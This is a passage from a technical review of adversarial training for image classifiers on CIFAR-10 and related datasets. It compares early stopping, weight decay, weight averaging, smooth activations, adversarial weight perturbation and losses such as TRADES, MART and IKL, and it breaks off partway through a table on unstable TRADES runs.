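In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) report that after 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on the training images but only 43% on the test images. This difference gives an idea of how much the network memorises. They note that with ordinary training on clean images, the gap between training and test accuracy is always below ten points.

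The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and keeping the one with the highest robust accuracy on images kept out of training. Rice and colleagues chose most of their best checkpoints on the test set, which could inflate the reported accuracy. To check, they chose a ResNet-18 checkpoint using 1,000 images set aside from the training set. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best there, so the effect was negligible in this case.

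Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights, cutout (which blanks out a patch of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images). At the end of training, these networks scored between 44.8% and 51.2%. Combining the remedies with early stopping raised the best checkpoint by 0.4 points at most. Only extra unlabelled images helped substantially, with a best checkpoint of 59.8%. Lowering the learning rate gradually instead of in sudden steps didn't prevent the decline either, and gave a lower peak. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) also got better results with sudden steps (50.80%) than with a smooth schedule (47.49%) in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*.

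Robust overfitting appears only on images the network has not seen, unlike the collapse that one-step training can cause, where a stronger attack finds errors even on the training images. A drawback of early stopping is that the most robust checkpoint is often not the one with the highest clean accuracy, as *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out. Early stopping is also less useful when the training set includes millions of generated images, a case covered in a later section.

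### How much of the earlier gains early stopping explains

Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the gains reported for newer algorithms over standard adversarial training. Their main evidence was a comparison with TRADES, a loss that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and adversarial inputs. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. Standard adversarial training, stopped at its best test checkpoint, reached 57.7% under the same attack. Under a slightly stronger version of the attack, TRADES reached 55.0% and standard training reached 56.8%.

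A sceptic could build a general argument on this result:

1. Earlier papers compared their methods with a badly trained baseline.
2. A well-trained baseline scores as high as the new methods.
3. A method that scores no higher than a well-trained baseline adds nothing.
4. Therefore the new methods added nothing.

The claim about bad baselines is well supported. Under AutoAttack, the original WRN-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, and the original TRADES network, which has the same architecture, scores 53.08%. Pang, Yang and colleagues later used standard adversarial training on this architecture with better settings, including early stopping, and got 52.19% (*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, 2020). Better settings therefore closed about eight points of the nine-point gap without any change to the loss.

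The claim of equal scores is a little too strong, because it is based on 20-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, the retrained baseline still scores about a point lower.

The weakest step in the sceptic's argument is inferring from equal scores that TRADES contributes nothing. That would be sound if both methods had equally good settings. The TRADES code already stopped training early, at epoch 76, one epoch after the learning rate fell. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%. The original comparison therefore set early-stopped TRADES against a baseline that trained for too long, which supports the sceptic. But TRADES was handicapped by its weight decay setting. Comparing a tuned baseline with an untuned new method is equally unfair and can hide a real gain.

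### Weight decay and inconsistent settings

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which keeps the network from relying on large weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, it multiplies each weight by 0.99995 per update, ignoring momentum. If the gradient doesn't offset this, a weight shrinks by about 2% over an epoch of 391 updates, compared with about 0.4% for a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴.

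Pang and colleagues went through the papers and code of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 and found little agreement on training settings. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, and each update used a batch of 32 to 256 images. Eight methods used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, nine used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and four used 1 × 10⁻⁴. Only two methods used early stopping.

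They then varied the settings one at a time. These are their results for a WRN-34-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Weight decay | Standard training, clean | Standard training, 10-step PGD | Standard training, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% | not tested |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 53.83% |

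Changing only the weight decay shifted robust accuracy by more than seven points under PGD and by 5.8 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy barely changed. Every figure comes from the best checkpoint, so early stopping doesn't explain the difference. Networks with smaller weight decay overfit sooner, so Pang and colleagues also tried cutting the learning rate before overfitting began. The network trained with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ was still the most robust.

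The settings of TRADES and of Rice and colleagues look almost identical but differ in weight decay, in how the attack chooses its random starting point, and in batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features. During the attack, TRADES normalises with stored averages, while Rice and colleagues use the averages of the current batch. Pang and colleagues put the combined effect of these differences at about five points of robust accuracy, nearly all of it from weight decay. On the six architectures they tested, the choice of averages changed robust accuracy by less than 0.6 points, although stored averages raised clean accuracy by about one to two points.

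Increasing the weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES on a WRN-34-20 from 50.59% to 54.39%. This put the 2019 method back at the top of the list for networks trained without extra images, where the previous best was 53.74%. On the original WRN-34-10, at the original perturbation budget of 0.031, TRADES with the higher weight decay averaged 54.28% over five runs. That is 2.4 points above a rerun with the original settings (51.85%), but only 1.2 points above the network that the TRADES team released (53.08%).

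The table also gives a fairer test of TRADES, which leads standard adversarial training by 2.2 points at the smaller weight decay and 1.6 at the larger one. On the WRN-34-20, the lead at the larger value is about one point. Gowal and colleagues got a similar result on a WRN-28-10. TRADES with early stopping reached 51.91% robust accuracy, while ten runs of standard adversarial training averaged 50.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.23. They said this contradicted Rice and colleagues.

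However, TRADES's extra point of robust accuracy came with a two-point drop in clean accuracy, and training on larger perturbations also trades clean accuracy for robustness. When Gowal and colleagues trained the baseline on perturbations of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255, it reached 51.81% robust accuracy at the usual test budget. That nearly closed the gap, but TRADES also improved with larger training perturbations, to 52.80% at 8.8/255. The sceptic seems to be right about most of the original nine-point gap but wrong about the last point or so.

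Most other settings in the study by Pang and colleagues had small effects. One was warm-up, which means starting with a small learning rate or perturbation budget and increasing it over the first epochs. Six versions on a ResNet-18 scored between 48.12% and 48.48%, against 48.51% without warm-up. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, had a larger effect. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam lowered the score by 4.5 points.

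Label smoothing trains the network to make slightly less certain predictions. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.2, the target probability is 82% for the correct class and 2% for each of the others, instead of 100% and 0%. Pang and colleagues found that the best amounts of smoothing raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.8 on the WRN-34-10. Because label smoothing can mask gradients, they also tried a 1,000-step PGD attack and an attack that uses only the network's outputs. Small gains remained under both, but only about 0.2 points under the second. Gowal and colleagues found no consistent benefit, as a smoothing of 0.1 lowered their score to 50.26% and 0.2 raised it to 51.25%. Run-to-run variation is about a quarter of a point, so label smoothing may improve robustness little or not at all.

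The same study also shows that a weak test can understate a loss of robustness. Some methods stop the training attack once it has done enough damage, so that the network learns from easier examples. This raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by three to four points. It lowered accuracy by at most one point under 10-step PGD, but by about two points or more under AutoAttack.

### Averaging the weights

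Early stopping picks one moment in training. Weight averaging combines many, by keeping a second copy of the network that changes more slowly:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Here θ stands for the current weights, θ′ for the averaged ones, and τ is a number just below 1. If τ is 0.995, the weights from 200 updates ago count about 37% as much as the current ones. Training continues on θ as usual, and only the finished classifier uses θ′. Each update depends on which images are in the batch, so the weights fluctuate around a good solution, and averaging cancels some of the fluctuation. The effect resembles combining the predictions of many networks, but only one network has to be run.

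On the WRN-28-10, Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 52.10% by averaging weights with τ at 0.995, and to 52.31% with the best τ they tried. The gain was slightly larger than the one they got from TRADES. With extra unlabelled images, averaging raised robust accuracy from 58.41% to 59.14% at 0.995 but lowered it to 57.16% at 0.999, so the best τ depends on the setup. Averaging also makes early stopping easier, because the averaged weights stayed near their peak robustness for about 25 epochs, while the ordinary weights are most robust only briefly, just after the learning rate falls.

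Separate groups using their own code found that weight averaging improves adversarial training, which makes the finding more credible. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) appeared a month before the paper by Gowal and colleagues, who believed that nobody had studied the combination. A group led by Tianlong Chen reported improvements on several datasets at about the same time.

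Weight averaging does not eliminate robust overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that the averaged weights of a WRN-28-10 also lose robustness after the learning rate falls. But averaging still helped when extra images had removed the overfitting, so it must also improve robustness in another way. Chen's group combined weight averaging with distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of other networks, and almost eliminated the late decline in robustness on CIFAR-10. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that this result did not consistently hold when the averaging settings changed.

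### Smooth activation functions

A network applies an activation function to each value it passes between layers. The usual choice, ReLU, returns zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Adversarial training uses this slope to compute two gradients, one for finding the perturbation and one for updating the weights. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) suspected that the jump makes both gradients less useful.

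They tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using a one-step attack in training and a 200-step PGD attack for the test, both with a budget of 4/255. The ReLU network had a robust accuracy of 33.0%. They then kept ReLU for the network's outputs but computed gradients as if it were softplus, a smooth curve close to ReLU:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right),\qquad \alpha=10$$

Using the smooth slope only to find perturbations raised robust accuracy to 34.5% but lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. Using it only to update the weights raised robust accuracy to 35.8% and also improved clean accuracy. Using it for both raised robust accuracy to 36.9%. The trained classifier still used ReLU in all three cases, so the gain came from better gradients during training.

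Replacing ReLU completely helped more. Softplus reached 38.7% robust accuracy, and SiLU (also called Swish), which multiplies the input by a value between 0 and 1 that grows with the input, reached 42.3%. Clean accuracy was 69.7% with SiLU and 68.8% with ReLU. Using more computation to train the ReLU network was less effective. A second attack step raised its robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points, which is consistent with robust overfitting.

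The nine-point gain on ImageNet shrank on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues measured 51.40% robust accuracy with SiLU against 50.80% with ReLU, and 59.54% against 58.41% when they added extra images. Other smooth functions gave no reliable benefit. Pang and colleagues gained 1.4 points by using softplus in a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, but at most about half a point on the larger WRN-34-10. The training attack may partly explain the difference from ImageNet, because Xie and colleagues used a single step, where a misleading gradient does the most harm, while the CIFAR-10 teams used ten.

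Weight decay complicates these comparisons too. In tests by Pang and colleagues, several smooth activation functions did much worse unless they were trained with a tenth of the usual weight decay. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared the functions at suitable values of weight decay and found that the smooth ones mostly did not beat ReLU under standard adversarial training, although SiLU helped under a more advanced training recipe.

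Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that smoothness is the wrong thing to compare. They look at how fast the slope changes, which the second derivative measures. A generalised SiLU makes this adjustable:

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},\qquad \max|\sigma''|=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

Ordinary SiLU has α = 1 and a maximum second derivative of 0.5. As α grows, the function approaches ReLU, whose slope changes abruptly at zero. Yu and colleagues tried values of α from 1 to 50 in three related families of functions. Robust accuracy peaked when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, and below about 15 the three families had nearly the same robust accuracy for a given maximum. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with a maximum second derivative of 7 scored 54.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.37% for ReLU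 and 48.08% for ordinary SiLU. Its clean accuracy was also two points higher than with ReLU. They found the same range on a WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-100 and with three training methods.

The proposed explanation is that an activation function with too little curvature is almost a straight line near zero, which limits what the network can learn, while too much curvature makes the loss change sharply when the weights move. The evidence is indirect, because the derivation assumes a fully connected network with a squared-error loss, and the sharpness measurements come from networks with ordinary training.

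Yu and colleagues' results also conflict with earlier ones. They found ordinary SiLU 3.3 points worse than ReLU, whereas Gowal and colleagues found it slightly better and Xie and colleagues found it far better. On ImageNet, SiLU also beat the softplus function with α = 10, whose maximum second derivative is 2.5, although softplus should do better according to the new theory. Yu and colleagues trained each network once and kept the original settings of each training method, so the weight decay may have suited some functions better than others. A gain of more than three points is too large to be random variation between runs, but the experiment should be rerun with weight decay tuned for each function.

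### Adversarial weight perturbation

Early stopping avoids the late decline by giving up the rest of training. Wu, Xia and Wang consider this wasteful, because a ResNet-18 stopped at around epoch 100 would have only about 60% robust accuracy on its own training images. They looked for a way to keep training without the decline, and noticed that the adversarial loss became more sensitive to changes in the weights as the decline set in. Small random changes to the weights barely affected the loss early in training, but raised it more and more steeply after the best checkpoint.

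Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) therefore attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\ \rho(w+v)$$

Here w stands for the weights, v for a change to them, and ρ for the average loss on adversarial examples. The limit applies to each layer l separately. With γ at 0.005, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 can change by at most 0.1. The limit is relative because multiplying one ReLU layer by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a fixed limit would restrict equivalent networks by different amounts.

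For each update, the trainer first creates adversarial images with ten steps of PGD. A single gradient step then moves the weights, up to the limit, in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch. The trainer computes the usual loss-lowering update at these worsened weights, then applies it to the original weights. The network therefore learns weights that still work well after small changes. Training takes about 8% longer with this method.

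Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) improves robustness beyond what early stopping achieves. On a ResNet-18, it raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.79% to 55.39%. Wu, Xia and Wang also tried random weight perturbations, which did not help at any size they tested. On a WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack, AWP raised the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training from 52.60% to 54.04% and that of TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%.

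The TRADES comparison is not quite fair. The 53.08% baseline matches the leaderboard score of the original network, which used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, while the version with AWP used 5 × 10⁻⁴. AWP's gain falls from 3.1 points to 2.2 when measured against the 53.94% that Pang and colleagues averaged with the larger value. That is still more than most new losses have kept after retuning.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) mainly to reduced robust overfitting, and finds that large perturbations lower even the best robust accuracy reached during training. The overfitting explanation fits another result from Wu, Xia and Wang. When training included 500,000 unlabelled images, which already reduce overfitting, AWP raised robust accuracy only from 59.53% to 60.05%.

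### The combined effect, and tests beyond CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks and then combined what had worked: TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a larger network. Without extra images, their WRN-70-16 reached 57.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A WRN-34-20 with the same recipe reached 56.86%, so the last increase in size added little. The same WRN-34-20 architecture had reached 52.91% with standard adversarial training and early stopping, so the recipe added about four points.

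This is close to the sum of the separate gains on the WRN-28-10: 1.1 points for TRADES, 1.3 for averaging, 0.6 for SiLU and 0.9 for a larger batch, which the final recipe also used. The match may be partly luck, because each gain is uncertain by a few tenths of a point. Pang and colleagues combined label smoothing, softplus and other settings, and found that the gains were not additive. Their best WRN-34-20, the retrained TRADES network, scored about 2.5 points lower than Gowal and colleagues' WRN-34-20.

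Gowal and colleagues then applied the recipe to other tests without retuning it:

| Test | Comparison network | Robust accuracy | Network with the recipe | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ResNet-50 | 69.24% | WRN-70-16 | 74.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 18.95% | WRN-70-16 | 30.03% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 7-layer network | 93.96% | WRN-28-10 | 96.34% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 50.08% | WRN-28-10 | 56.83% |

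Most of these comparisons combine the recipe with a much larger network than the baseline's. The SVHN result is the most informative because both networks have the same architecture and the baseline used early stopping. The recipe gained 6.8 points there, more than on CIFAR-10. These comparisons test the recipe only as a whole, so they don't show how much averaging or SiLU contributed on each dataset.

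Wu, Xia and Wang tested AWP on SVHN and CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 and both norms, and it improved the best checkpoint in every case. On CIFAR-100 under the ℓ∞ budget, robust accuracy rose from 27.22% to 30.71%. The 27.22% baseline is close to the 28.1% that Rice and colleagues got with the same architecture. On SVHN, AWP raised robust accuracy from 53.36% to 59.12%, but Rice and colleagues had reached 61.0% with early stopping alone. One evaluation used a 20-step attack and the other a ten-step attack, which may explain some of the gap. A weak baseline could explain the rest, so the SVHN gain is less certain than the CIFAR-100 gain.

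Pang and colleagues worked only with CIFAR-10 and cautioned that their conclusions might not hold for other datasets. Their preferred weight decay also improved two faster forms of adversarial training, by 1.1 and 1.4 points.

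## Losses that pull clean and adversarial outputs together

Better training settings closed most of the original gap between standard adversarial training and TRADES, but TRADES still led by one or two points. Its loss penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and its attacked copy, whereas the loss in standard adversarial training doesn't compare the two. Several other methods add a similar penalty, but their robustness to strong attacks varies widely.

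### Logit pairing

An early version works on the logits, the raw class scores. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried three penalties:

- Adversarial logit pairing penalises the squared distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked copy. If the logits are (4, 2, 1) for the image and (3, 3, 1) for the copy, the squared distance is 2.
- Clean logit pairing does the same for two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes.
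- Logit squeezing penalises large logits.

Kannan and colleagues first used clean pairing as a control, to separate the benefit of the penalty itself from that of matching an image with its own attacked copy. They were surprised that it produced high robust accuracy on MNIST and SVHN. Clean pairing and squeezing need no attacks during training, so they looked like a substitute for adversarial training that required less computation.

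The largest claimed gain came from adversarial pairing on ImageNet, where accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% with adversarial training to 27.9%. The attacks had a budget of 16/255, four times the one RobustBench uses, and took at most ten steps. They were targeted, meaning the attacker had to produce one particular wrong class. The gains were smaller on MNIST (93.2% to 96.4%) and SVHN (44.4% to 46.9%).

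Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model predicted the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. The penalty had made the loss surface bumpier, so the attack needed more steps. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures, including the 27.9%, came from other models they had not released, so the attack had not tested those figures.

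Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own networks with all three penalties. They attacked these networks using PGD with its usual settings, then with tuned step sizes and many random restarts. The strongest attack used 200 large steps and 10,000 restarts on MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, and 400 steps and 100 restarts on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255.

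| Training | MNIST, usual PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, usual PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Clean images, adversarial pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial images | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial images, adversarial pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
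| All adversarial images | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| All adversarial images, adversarial pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Clean pairing and squeezing gave almost no real robustness. They masked gradients, and the usual PGD settings were too weak to reveal it.

The evidence for adversarial pairing is less clear. When half the training images were clean, pairing raised adversarial accuracy by 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10, and from 9.4% to 13.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When every training image was adversarial, pairing lowered adversarial accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised adversarial accuracy by 0.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2. Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000 images per network, so the standard error is about one point and the MNIST gain could be chance. The larger gains on the other two datasets are less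 likely to be chance. Pairing may mostly compensate for the robustness that a network loses by training on clean images.

The row for clean images with adversarial pairing matters most for later work. That network learned the labels only from clean images and got its robustness only from the penalty, yet on CIFAR-10 it was more robust than the network trained entirely on adversarial images. TRADES splits its loss in the same way.

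### Two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived TRADES by splitting a classifier's errors under attack in two:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The robust error R_rob is the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified. It is the sum of the natural error R_nat and the boundary error R_bdy. R_nat is the share that the network misclassifies before any attack. R_bdy is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie so close to the border between two classes that a permitted perturbation can push them across.

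On RobustBench, the original network from standard adversarial training has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of at least 43.1%. For the original TRADES network, the figures are 15.1% and 31.8%. In every hundred images, TRADES mislabels about two more clean ones, but there are about eleven fewer that it labels correctly until they are attacked.

Natural error and robust error can conflict even for a perfect learner. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes in strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can move any input into the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

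A network can't train directly on either error, because both are counts and a count has no useful gradient. Training needs a smooth quantity that is never smaller than the count. With two classes, the network can output a single number f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. If an image is close to the border, some perturbation changes the sign of the output, and the product f(x)f(x+δ) is then zero or negative. Now take a decreasing function φ that is never negative and equals at least 1 at zero, such as log₂(1+e⁻ᵃ). Applied to that product, it gives at least 1 for every such image, so

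$$R_{\text{bdy}}\le\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\left(\frac{f(x)\,f(x+\delta)}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

for any positive λ. The correct label doesn't appear on the right-hand side, which only compares the network's two outputs. Methods that train on unlabelled images rely on this property.

For more than two classes, the usual implementation measures the difference with the KL divergence and takes the natural error from the cross-entropy on the clean image:

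$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\right)$$

Here p(x) denotes the predicted probabilities, and β, which corresponds to 1/λ, sets the penalty's weight. Zhang and colleagues proved that their two-class bound is the best possible in the worst case. The proof doesn't cover the practical loss, which handles many classes and omits a transformation that the theorem applies to the natural error, so the case for TRADES on CIFAR-10 depends on experiments.

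During training, PGD now searches for the perturbation that moves the output furthest from the clean output, regardless of the label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack starts by adding a tiny amount of random noise.

### What β does

Suppose a network with two classes gives a clean image the probabilities (0.7, 0.3), where the first class is correct, and the attack moves them to (0.5, 0.5). The clean cross-entropy is −ln 0.7, or 0.357. The divergence is

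$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}=0.082$$

With β at 6, the usual value, the TRADES loss is 0.357 + 6 × 0.082, or about 0.85. Standard adversarial training uses only the attacked prediction, so its loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

The effect of β is easier to see with a second network, which is less confident but gives (0.6, 0.4) both before and after the attack. Its penalty is zero, so its loss is 0.51 for every β.

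| β | Loss of the confident network | Loss of the steady network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

Training favours the confident network when β is below about 1.9 and the steady one above that. Zhang and colleagues measured the same exchange on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
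| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a much larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 1 to 2 added 3.5 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 added one point and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, an easier task, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

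TRADES closely resembles logit pairing, but the extra attack steps that ruined the released logit pairing model made almost no difference to it. Zhang and colleagues' WRN-34-10, trained with β at 6, had 56.61% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000. AutoAttack later lowered its accuracy by about three points, roughly the same drop as for standard adversarial training. An entry based on TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which the attackers saw only the predicted labels.

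### MART and the images a network gets wrong

TRADES applies the same penalty weight to every image. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked whether images that the network mislabels even without an attack should count differently. They adversarially trained a small network to 87% accuracy on the training images, then collected the 13% it got wrong and an equal number that it got right. They then retrained the network several times, treating one of the two sets differently each time.

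Leaving misclassified images unattacked during training lowered robustness sharply, while leaving correctly classified images unattacked had little effect. The strength of the attack on the misclassified images also made little difference. Adding a KL penalty for the misclassified images improved robustness a lot, and by more than adding it for the correctly classified ones.

Their method, misclassification aware adversarial training (MART), builds this into the loss:

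$$-\log p_y(\hat x)-\log\left(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat x)\right)+\lambda\left(1-p_y(x)\right)\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\right)$$

MART changes TRADES in three ways. First, it computes the cross-entropy on the attacked image instead of the clean one, and adds a term that penalises confidence in the strongest wrong class. Second, it multiplies the KL penalty by the total probability the model gives to wrong classes on the clean image, so an image whose correct class gets 10% has nine times the weight of one whose correct class gets 90%. Third, its training attack maximises the cross-entropy, as in standard adversarial training.

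In the two-class example with λ at 6, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, so the penalty is weighted by 0.3 and shrinks from 0.49 to 0.15. The first two terms, which use the label, are 0.69 each and now make up most of the loss.

On a WRN-34-10, Wang and colleagues reported accuracy under 20-step PGD of 58.56% for MART and 56.40% for TRADES, each at its best checkpoint. Clean accuracy was almost equal, at 84.17% for MART and 84.22% for TRADES. MART was also 2.6 points ahead under an attack on the margin between logits. They checked for gradient masking and found that multi-step attacks were stronger than one-step attacks, white-box attacks were stronger than black-box attacks, and an attack without gradients did no better than PGD.

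MART does less well under AutoAttack. With 500,000 unlabelled images, Wang and colleagues reported 65.04% robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10, compared with 63.10% for a method that uses the TRADES loss on the same kind of data. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, lists the two at 56.29% and 59.53%, which puts MART three points behind instead of two ahead. The listed MART network has a clean accuracy of 87.50% instead of the published 86.30%, which suggests a different training run, but that alone could hardly explain a drop of almost nine points. MART clearly produces robust networks, but its advantage over TRADES is doubtful, at least with unlabelled data.

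### Taking the KL divergence apart

The improved KL loss (IKL) changes the penalty itself. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that the KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k}[p_jp_k]\left(\Delta_{jk}-[\Delta'_{jk}]\right)^2-\sum_j[p_j]\log q_j$$

Here p and q are the clean and attacked probabilities. Δ_jk is the clean logit of class j minus that of class k, and Δ′_jk is the same difference for the attacked image. Square brackets mark quantities that training treats as constants. The first part is a weighted squared error that moves only the clean output, towards the attacked one. The second is a cross-entropy that moves only the attacked output, towards the clean one.

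In the running example, the clean logits differ by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and the attacked logits are equal. The gradient for the correct class's clean logit is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.85 ≈ 0.18, and the gradient for its attacked logit is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the network's confidence on the attacked image and lowers it on the clean one by nearly as much. This is one reason a large β reduces clean accuracy.

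IKL removes the brackets around Δ′, so the squared error also contributes to the gradient at the attacked output. If both parts keep their weights, that gradient grows from −0.2 to about −0.38. The change matters more in distillation, where a fixed teacher network supplies the first output and the squared error would otherwise have no effect. IKL also replaces the weights p_jp_k, which depend on a single prediction, with weights based on the whole class, because a hard image that the network gets badly wrong would otherwise supply misleading weights.

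A comparison in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) shows how much the gain depends on the data. All the robust accuracies are AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10.

| Training data | Network | Loss | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | WRN-34-10 | Baseline | 84.62% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| CIFAR-10 only | WRN-34-10 | IKL | 85.31% | 57.15% | 61.86% |
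| With 20 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | Baseline | 92.44% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| With 20 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | IKL | 92.16% | 67.75% | 69.61% |

Without generated images, IKL gains 1.9 points of robust accuracy and some clean accuracy. With them, the robust gain shrinks to 0.4 points and clean accuracy falls slightly. That gain is 44 of the 10,000 test images, which would be statistically significant only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 500. In both settings, IKL also loses about half a point against ℓ2 attacks, which the networks had not trained on. Adversarial weight perturbation also gains less with extra data, so IKL may likewise work partly by reducing overfitting.

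### When TRADES masks gradients

TRADES has a failure of its own, which went largely unnoticed for five years. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with β at 3, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs came out like this:

| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
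|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network is only half as robust as the other under AutoAttack, even though it has higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD. Square Attack found far more errors than PGD, which suggests gradient masking. Early stopping can make this problem worse, because choosing the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy tends to select one with masked gradients.

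Li and colleagues then trained ten networks on CIFAR-100 for each of several settings. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack.

| Batch size | Learning rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
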